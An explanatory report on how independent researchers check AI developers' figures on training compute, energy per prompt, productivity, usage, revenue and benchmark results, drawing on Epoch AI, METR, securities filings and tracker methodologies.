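*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main model. Nine of the 100 items concern compute, including the amount used in the final training run, the total with experiments counted, the number and type of chips, and the energy consumed.

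Developers disclosed 26% of the nine compute items on average. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, raised that average by disclosing all nine, while the other eleven developers averaged 12%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none, and Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI disclosed one each. The only item that most developers disclosed was who supplied their computing.

The average score across all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New questions and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall, but some developers did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

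Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. The highest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which probably understates the real growth because the companies most likely to exceed that number have stopped reporting. The report also says that nobody can fully substantiate recent comparisons of American and Chinese compute, since American developers have not reported theirs. Its compute data come from Epoch, so it cannot serve as an independent check on Epoch's estimates.

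Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP shows where the gaps in the compute data are. The list runs to about mid-2025 and includes 33 models, each graded by how precisely Epoch could estimate its training compute.

| Developer | High precision | Low precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All others | 9 | 5 | 0 |

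Three companies made 19 of the 33 models, and Epoch had no high-precision estimate for any of those 19. For eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no number. It inferred from the models' performance and the number of chips their developers had that training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Wan and colleagues suggest that developers withhold compute figures because they regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. That would fit the fact that the developers of the models with the highest estimated compute disclose the least. IBM and Writer have less to protect. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, whereas Anthropic has said that training alone cost a few tens of millions of dollars for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. IBM and Writer show that a company can publish these figures, but not that a frontier company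 could do so without putting itself at a disadvantage.

### How outsiders estimate compute

The preferred method is to count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule for language models:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the model does two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the formula counts only that fraction. The formula is approximate because it ignores some of the work of relating tokens to one another in long texts.

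The second method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of their chips' peak speed, a share known as utilisation, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch assumed a utilisation of 30% when it estimated the training compute of OpenAI's image model iGPT-L. OpenAI said in 2020 that it had trained the model for about 2,500 chip-days. Epoch multiplied that by a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second and by the 30%, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

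When a developer reveals only the number of chips, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, estimates of training compute vary widely. If the training run could have lasted anywhere from two to four months, at 30–50% utilisation, the highest estimate would be 3.3 times the lowest, even with agreement on the chips' speed.

If a developer reveals too little for either method, Epoch can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate how much compute a new model's scores would normally require. To test this, Epoch hid the true figure for each known model in turn and tried to recover it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which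 would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

Epoch's method of estimating training compute from reported benchmark scores depends on developers' claims. A developer that tuned its model for popular tests would raise the estimate of its compute. The method will also overestimate compute for models from developers that train more efficiently. Epoch doesn't apply it to reasoning models, which do extra computation when they answer. It also advises researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the argument would be circular.

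Researchers can also estimate compute from training cost. Epoch used Anthropic's remark about a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a ninefold range. For Mistral Large, it combined a known training cost with a chip rental company's rates.

Epoch's documentation gives a 90% confidence interval for each of three grades. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Each model gets a single grade for its compute, parameters and data, based on whichever is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade suggests.

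The grades are also partly a matter of judgement. Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, but the list of large models labels the same estimate "low-precision". For Claude Opus 4, which the list labels speculative, Epoch thinks the true figure probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a fourfold range that is far narrower than the grade alone would imply.

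### DeepSeek-V3, estimated both ways

DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, but it remains useful because its developer published the inputs for both main methods. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

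DeepSeek also reported that this stage of training, called pre-training, took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. Epoch AI lists the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in a 16-bit number format. If the chips had run at that speed throughout, they would have performed:

2.664 million × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The figure from counting operations is about 35% of the most the chips could have performed in the reported chip-hours, so the two sets of inputs agree if utilisation was 35%, which is well within the normal range. An estimate from the chip-hours alone, assuming 30–50% utilisation, would have been between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the figure from counting operations.

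In its own check, Epoch AI put utilisation at about 23%. The amount of work per chip was the same, but Epoch AI compared it with the H800's higher peak speed in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the training. It also assumed a slower version of the chip. A utilisation figure therefore means little without the peak speed used to calculate it.

The agreement shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, but they could still be false. If DeepSeek had reported half the real chip-hours and everything else correctly, the calculated utilisation would have been about 69%, which would have made outsiders suspicious. If it had halved both the chip-hours and the tokens, the result would still have been 35%. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters, because the model is free to download, but DeepSeek is the only source for the tokens and the chip-hours.

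Some people doubted the total because DeepSeek-V3 seemed too capable to have been trained with so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributed the difference to better design, since Llama lacked many of the features that make DeepSeek-V3 efficient. The doubters were in effect estimating compute from performance, a method that had overestimated the compute for DeepSeek's previous model by a factor of 4.6.

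Few newer models allow the same check. IBM's Granite 3.3, from 2025, should be one of them, because IBM disclosed its size, the amount of data, the hardware and the training time. For the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, outsiders often lack the inputs for even one of the two calculations.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which many people took to be the cost of creating the model. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.33 million, and the rest covers later stages that extended the length of text the model could handle and refined its answers.

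DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only chip time in the official training run, at a hypothetical rental price. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Nathan Lambert warned readers against the popular interpretation in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. After a reader pointed out DeepSeek's caveat, Lambert added a note that his criticism was mainly of the public reaction. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, concluded that the figure was probably only a small part of the total bill, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*.

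These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are estimates of different things. The training run itself could plausibly have cost as little as DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI's study of AI companies' research spending, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumes pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, those ranges give a cost of between $4 million and $18 million. DeepSeek's figure is near the low end of that range.

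DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is far too low as an estimate of what the model cost to develop. IBM is one of the few companies to have published a breakdown of development costs. Of the $10 million it spent on Granite 3 8B, $2 million went to the final pre-training run, $4 million to preparing the data, $2 million to trial runs to choose settings, and $2 million to later training and related experiments. If DeepSeek had spent in the same proportions, V3 would have cost about $27 million. That is only an illustration, since IBM's model was much smaller and another company, Writer, reported a very different split, with about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development.

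### An estimate overtaken by disclosure

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it built by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts. DeepSeek did not at first say how much computation it had used, so Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated it. Epoch AI later cited the estimate as about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pre-training V3.

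DeepSeek then reported in *Nature* that training R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. A technical summary, *DeepSeek R1*, breaks this down into 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, 5,000 for creating training data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The $294,000 covers all 147,000 hours at $2 an hour. Even if all of those hours count towards R1, Erdil's estimate was 3.4 times too high.

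The estimate of operations was further off. Even running nonstop at their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed only 5.2 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than Erdil's total. In its study of research spending, Epoch assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning. At that rate, the chips performed between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 operations, so the estimate was 6 to 23 times too high. The gap would shrink but not disappear if the chips did most of this work in the faster 8-bit format.

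Epoch had called the estimate uncertain, but it was the best available guide to how developers trained reasoning models. It also served as a baseline for guesses about OpenAI's o1, so an error could have spread to other figures. DeepSeek's replacement figure is again self-reported. Reviewers for *Nature* read the paper, but they probably did not inspect the company's computer records. The $294,000 is easy to misread in the same way as the $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of V3, which R1 required. Together, the two come to about $5.9 million.

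Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5 are also hard to reconcile. Its list of large models gives an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. A later newsletter, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), puts the cost of pre-training at about $200 million, and a footnote suggests that the total cost was slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same cost per operation, $200 million would have bought about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly three times the figure in the list, and the total would have bought nearly 5 × 10^26.

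Epoch's pages are inconsistent about which training run is the largest. Its summary of key findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known, but its database gives an estimate for Astra that is almost twice as high.

### Why one number says less than it used to

Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything that followed. A single figure for the final training run therefore mostly measured pre-training, and models with higher figures were usually better. Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between that figure and performance. Epoch estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the reduction varies by benchmark.

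This probably explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Ranking the two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order for those tasks. The chip time needed for each operation also differs between pre-training and reinforcement learning. If utilisation is 25% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, the same number of operations takes two and a half times as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning.

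Synthetic data makes it unclear what counts as a model's training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, which then learns more from each operation of its own training. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it may count the same operations towards several models, but leaving it out lets a developer make a model's training compute look small by shifting much of the work to another model.

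Most of a developer's research compute goes to experiments, abandoned designs and models that the public never sees, rather than to final training runs. Epoch concluded this by comparing the total research spending of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of the models they released. Using projections in the press, Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

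Epoch has begun to publish figures for whole companies as well as single models. In September 2026 it released *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates of the computing power available to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates cover capacity that a developer rents or owns, whether it is used for research or to run models for customers. They include the compute used in discarded experiments, which a figure for one model omits, but they can't show how much compute went into any particular model.

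### What the law requires developers to report

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or after learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require the developer or the Commission to publish the compute figures.

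California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These duties depend on how much compute the developer used, but the developer need not disclose the figure. Evaluators who work inside a company may see it, but the public has to rely on estimates.

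Epoch's main figure for a model excludes fine-tuning compute, which Epoch records separately, but the laws count it. The preamble to the European Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data as well as pre-training, and California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model just below a threshold in Epoch's database could therefore be above it under the law, even if Epoch's estimate were exact.

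In Europe this matters most for mid-sized models, because the largest are far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list. Of those estimates, 14 were no more than three times the threshold, so an error that even a "Confident" grade allows could remove those models from the list. Epoch named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but might be above it.

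California's higher threshold will soon raise the same difficulty. xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It warned that such projections are probably undercounts, because developers are less likely to document models that cross a threshold as it falls further behind the frontier.

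## Can developers' figures on energy, productivity, use and revenue be checked?

Outsiders can run their own productivity experiments, but they cannot repeat Google's measurement of how much energy a prompt uses or measure what people do in private conversations with a chatbot. They also have little chance of checking a private company's revenue. Once a company sells shares to the public, US law requires it to publish its accounts and lets investors sue over serious errors in them.

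### Energy per prompt

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) based this figure on power readings from the machines that served Gemini and on Google's own count of prompts.

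The specialised chips that run the models used 0.14 Wh of the total, the computers hosting them 0.06 Wh, idle reserve machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh. The researchers, who all worked at Google, left out training, data storage, outside networks and users' own devices. Their figure covers only text prompts to the assistant, so it is a poor guide to the long tasks that AI agents now carry out.

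Google could have used a narrower method that gave a lower figure, 0.10 Wh, by counting only the specialised chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centres. Elsworth and colleagues reported that figure too, to show how much the narrower method leaves out. They also listed earlier estimates, which vary widely.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Wh per prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
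| Alex de Vries, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | about 3 | Chip specifications and assumed prompt lengths |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | about 0.3 | Newer chips and an assumed model size |
| EcoLogits | A short answer of 50 tokens | 1.83 to 6.95 | A statistical model of chip power |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025 | Average ChatGPT prompt | 0.34 | Not explained |
| Google, 2025 | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Power readings from its own machines |

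Epoch's estimate makes Google's figure more plausible, because Epoch had no access to either company's machines and still arrived at a similar number. But the estimate is for a different company's model, so it can't confirm Google's measurement. Outsiders can measure open-weight models directly, although the results depend heavily on the set-up. Two measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B differed sixfold. Some tests process one prompt at a time, whereas a busy service processes many together and uses less energy on each.

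Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is open to criticism because it is a poor guide to total consumption. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest and would pull up the mean. That is a good reason if the aim is to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts will underestimate the total because it doesn't fully count the electricity used by the heavy prompts.

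Google's published median is based on each model's average energy per prompt, not on the energy used by individual prompts. Google ranked its models by that average and reported the average for the model that served the prompt at the halfway point. Suppose 51% of prompts went to a model averaging 0.24 Wh and 49% to one averaging 2 Wh. Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, although the mean would be 1.1 Wh. If 2% of all prompts then moved from the first model to the second, the published median would rise to 2 Wh.

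Google claims that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than any of the estimates in the table. Google attributes most of the fall to better models, including smaller ones. Some of the fall could have happened all at once, when the median prompt went from being one handled by a large model to one handled by a small model. Google did not publish the share of prompts that each model handled, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

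The emissions figure depends on a choice between two standard accounting methods. Google used the market-based method, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys. The location-based method counts the emissions of the grids that supply its data centres, whatever the company has bought. For 2024 the two methods gave Google 94 and 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, respectively. With 0.01 grams added for making and maintaining the hardware, a median prompt emits:

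Market-based: 0.24 × 0.094 + 0.01 ≈ 0.03 grams

Location-based: 0.24 × 0.345 + 0.01 ≈ 0.09 grams

Google published only the market-based result, but it also gave the grid figure needed to calculate the location-based one. Between 2023 and 2024, its market-based emissions per kilowatt-hour fell 30%, while the location-based figure fell only 6%. Most of the 30% fall therefore came from buying more clean electricity. These purchases may well help to clean up the grid, but readers need the location-based figure to know what Google's data centres add to local emissions.

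Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers cooling at the data centres but not the generation of their electricity. Google contrasts it with the 45 millilitres that Mistral reported for a 400-token answer, but the two companies may have counted different things. Mistral's figure came from a life-cycle assessment made with the French environmental agency and a consulting firm.

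An outsider can check Google's arithmetic and question its choices, but would need the company's power readings and prompt counts to repeat the measurement. Altman's 0.34 Wh figure is weaker evidence because he did not explain what it included.

### Productivity and the trouble with asking people

Surveys of how much time AI saves are useful only if people can judge this accurately. METR tested whether they can in a randomised trial of experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and they supplied 246 tasks. The researchers decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When it was allowed, the programmers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

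Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

These programmers had no AI product to sell, so their estimates were probably sincere. Anthropic's internal estimates of how much AI speeds up its research need the same caution, as does OpenAI's finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day, if that finding rests on users' own estimates. The trial does not show that such estimates are always too high, because it involved few people, all of whom knew their projects very well, and the tools are now long out of date.

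METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| | First trial, early 2025 | Second trial, returning programmers | Second trial, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
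| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The direction of the estimates changed in the second trial, but both of its intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped these programmers up by more than the estimates suggest, because many of the people and tasks likely to benefit were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

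The spread of AI agents made it harder to measure the time spent on each task. A programmer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, and has to decide how many minutes to record for each. Some participants also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI.

METR's argument that the true speed-up is larger assumes that the programmers who expected the most from AI would have gained the most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because programmers' expectations there were wrong on average. But programmers could still have been right about which tasks would benefit most, and they would be unlikely to misjudge a task that AI finishes in two hours instead of twenty.

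Similar selection may have affected the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he left important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work, where he thought AI might have helped more. He predicted that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

METR released the data from both trials, so outsiders can reanalyse its results. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and estimates how large it might be if the missing programmers and tasks were included. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the estimate is about 20%. This can't replace the missing data, but it gives some idea of how much the gaps might matter.

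METR is considering several other designs. One would have each person use AI for every task or for none, which would prevent people from holding back particular tasks but might lead even more of them to refuse to join. Another would assign the tasks, which would solve the selection problem, but METR would then be studying work that programmers had not chosen. METR has also returned to surveys. In May 2026 it asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work, but warned that respondents have difficulty answering such questions accurately (METR, 2026).

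### What people use chatbots for

Only the developers have a full record of how people use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index uses Claude to sort conversations by task and match them to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In OpenAI's usage studies, language models label messages by purpose, such as work or personal use. This lets the companies analyse huge numbers of conversations without staff reading them.

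The labels can distort the results even if nobody intends it. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the conversations about some topic but also wrongly includes 10% of the others. If the topic's true share is 50%, the errors cancel out and the measured share is also 50%. If the true share is 10%, the measured share is 18%. Readers therefore need to know the error rates before they trust a figure for a rare use, such as asking for medical or emotional help.

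Outsiders can try a classifier on conversations that users have made public, but those users may not be typical. Rerunning the study would require the private conversations, which developers have good reasons not to share. Independent researchers can survey people about what they use chatbots for, though METR's first trial suggests that people may not report accurately on their own work. Even an accurate count describes only one company's customers. If the share of conversations about programming rises, people may be programming more with AI, or the company may have attracted more programmers.

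Developers also choose which findings to release. Tom Cunningham was one of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2025 amid allegations that it was reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. In a farewell message, he wrote that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek, citing WIRED. He then joined METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* describes the team as a small group inside an AI lab that cannot be "the sole source of truth".

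Outsiders can't see any work that OpenAI held back, so they can't judge how much it would have changed the picture.

### How OpenAI's revenue was both $70 billion and $50 billion

The revenue figures that AI companies quote are usually annualised, which means that they project recent sales over a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of sales by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

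The companies differ more in how they treat sales through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. If a customer pays a provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and counts the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales, which Semafor put at 20 cents of each dollar. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on whether the AI company or the cloud provider controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna notes that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about this.

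On 29 September 2026 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion. Mills then explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that investors had wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, so the higher figure came from an attempt to count OpenAI's partner sales in full, as Anthropic does.

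Counting partner sales in full would account for the whole $20 billion difference only if those sales were very large. If OpenAI keeps 20 cents of each dollar, customers would have to be spending $25 billion a year through partners. In April, Semafor's source put the difference between the two methods at up to $8 billion, so it would have had to grow to two and a half times that in about five months. This is possible, because OpenAI was growing quickly and its share varies between partners.

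Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, collected other explanations. A source told The Information that the $70 billion was one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The investor may have wrongly applied that percentage to the figure of more than $40 billion reported in mid-August, since 70% growth from $40 billion gives $68 billion. If revenue instead grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the end of June and would have passed $40 billion around mid-August. The $50 billion figure therefore fits the other reports better, although the August figure included some Microsoft sales that OpenAI no longer shared in.

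Accounts of who produced the higher number also conflict. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors, while a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI. On 9 October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that OpenAI's quarterly performance was almost 20% below its internal projections.

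Accounting differences explain much less of the revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. In early September the reported figures were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that using OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6–10%. Anthropic would still be about $19–21 billion ahead.

Annualised revenue can also exceed revenue for the whole year without being exaggerated, because the two measure different things. Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025* reports Friar's statement that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. The company's audited revenue for the whole year was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The two figures are consistent, since a steady rise from $6 billion to $20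 billion averages $13 billion.

An outsider's estimate of the same year's revenue was much lower. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, by Ed Zitron of Where's Your Ed At, used documents showing that OpenAI had paid Microsoft $865.9 million in revenue share through September. At a 20% share, this implied revenue of at least $4.3 billion. Assuming steady growth, the audited total suggests about $8.4 billion for those nine months. Zitron had called his figure a minimum, so it was not strictly wrong, but he also suspected that OpenAI's larger claims relied on creative measurement. He later obtained the audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified.

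### Figures in a securities filing

Companies seldom face consequences for leaking a flattering number to a reporter, but to offer shares to the American public they must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contains a material error or omission, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they show they took reasonable care, and so can the auditors for the accounts they certified. All of them therefore have a reason to challenge a doubtful figure before it is published.

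Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was filed on 26 October and took effect on 18 November, when Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83. According to the statement's cover page, no regulator, including the SEC, has passed judgement on the document's accuracy or adequacy, and claiming otherwise is a crime.

The filing replaced scattered reports with a consistent series, which IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) summarises as revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, from an amended filing. Four such quarters would make $67.8 billion, so the annualised figure of $65 billion that newspapers had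 reported for July was realistic. However, the quarterly accounts are unaudited and still count partner sales in full. The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic, once released, should show how the company justified that method.

Some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter because the figures in its October filing stopped at the end of June. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this unrealistic, since the company had only 26 days to prepare full accounts, and he expected the next amendment to include them. The amendment came a week after the first filing and included the accounts.

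Even legally binding figures need careful reading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $693 million. Mowshowitz attributes the difference to the company's rising value, which increased the recorded cost of notes that investors could convert into shares.

He also cites a Bloomberg report, published before the amendment, of third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion. The revenue was within 1% of the figure Anthropic later filed, but the filing showed an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic's operating costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. If the adjusted figure excluded these charges, they would explain most of the difference between the reported profit and the filed loss.

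## What do independent trackers do to avoid relying on developers' word?

Independent trackers mostly run the tests themselves, because developers choose the conditions that suit their own models. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, gave an early example in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). When Google needed a score that would put Gemini 1.0 Ultra ahead of GPT-4 on the knowledge test MMLU, it wrote 32 worked examples for every topic and showed them to the model. A tracker that runs its own tests makes such choices instead of the developer, but it also has to get access to the model and pay for the runs.

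### One harness for every model

Artificial Analysis tests every model with the same prompts and scoring rules, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It sets the temperature at 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. This prevents a company from giving its own model a better prompt or running a rival at a lower setting.

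Trackers have no standard set of test conditions to adopt. Epoch AI compared four software libraries for running GPQA Diamond and found that each worded the question differently. Their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's library gave some models a different opening instruction from others. These choices matter little on GPQA Diamond, but the harness matters much more on tests where a model uses tools, so a tracker needs to use the same harness throughout to compare models.

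Using the same harness for every model can still favour some of them, because developers train their models to work in different ways. ARC Prize's original harness for ARC-AGI-3 made GPT-5.6 Sol start its reasoning afresh after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to summarise a conversation that grows too long, so under this harness they lost plans they would normally have kept. A model that wrote its plans into its visible notes would have lost less.

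The interface a tracker uses to connect to a model can also affect the model's score. According to its documentation, Epoch AI runs OpenAI's models through an older interface called Chat Completions. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer one. Anthropic supports only some of Claude's features through an interface built to OpenAI's design, so a tracker that used that design for every company would be consistent but would put Claude at a disadvantage.

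François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said in a reply reported by The Decoder that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue", since companies offer different settings, but thought it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

Open-weight models pose a further problem because the tracker has to choose a company to host them. When Epoch compared hosts, several set the token limit too low for gpt-oss 120B to complete GPQA Diamond properly. In this experiment, Epoch counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer. For its published scores, it normally reruns failed requests until the errors are gone, so these failures should affect those scores less.

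Testers check that a host works properly by trying to reproduce a score they already know. If that score came from the developer, they are partly relying on the developer's word again. A tracker that looks for faults while its own score is below the developer's, and stops once the two match, will tend to confirm the developer's figure even if that figure is slightly inflated.

### Testing as an ordinary customer

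A developer that gives a tracker a private connection could use it to serve a better model than the one it sells. Artificial Analysis therefore has a "mystery shopper" policy. It opens accounts that developers can't trace to it and repeats its tests through them. Hill-Smith said that no developer had objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat.

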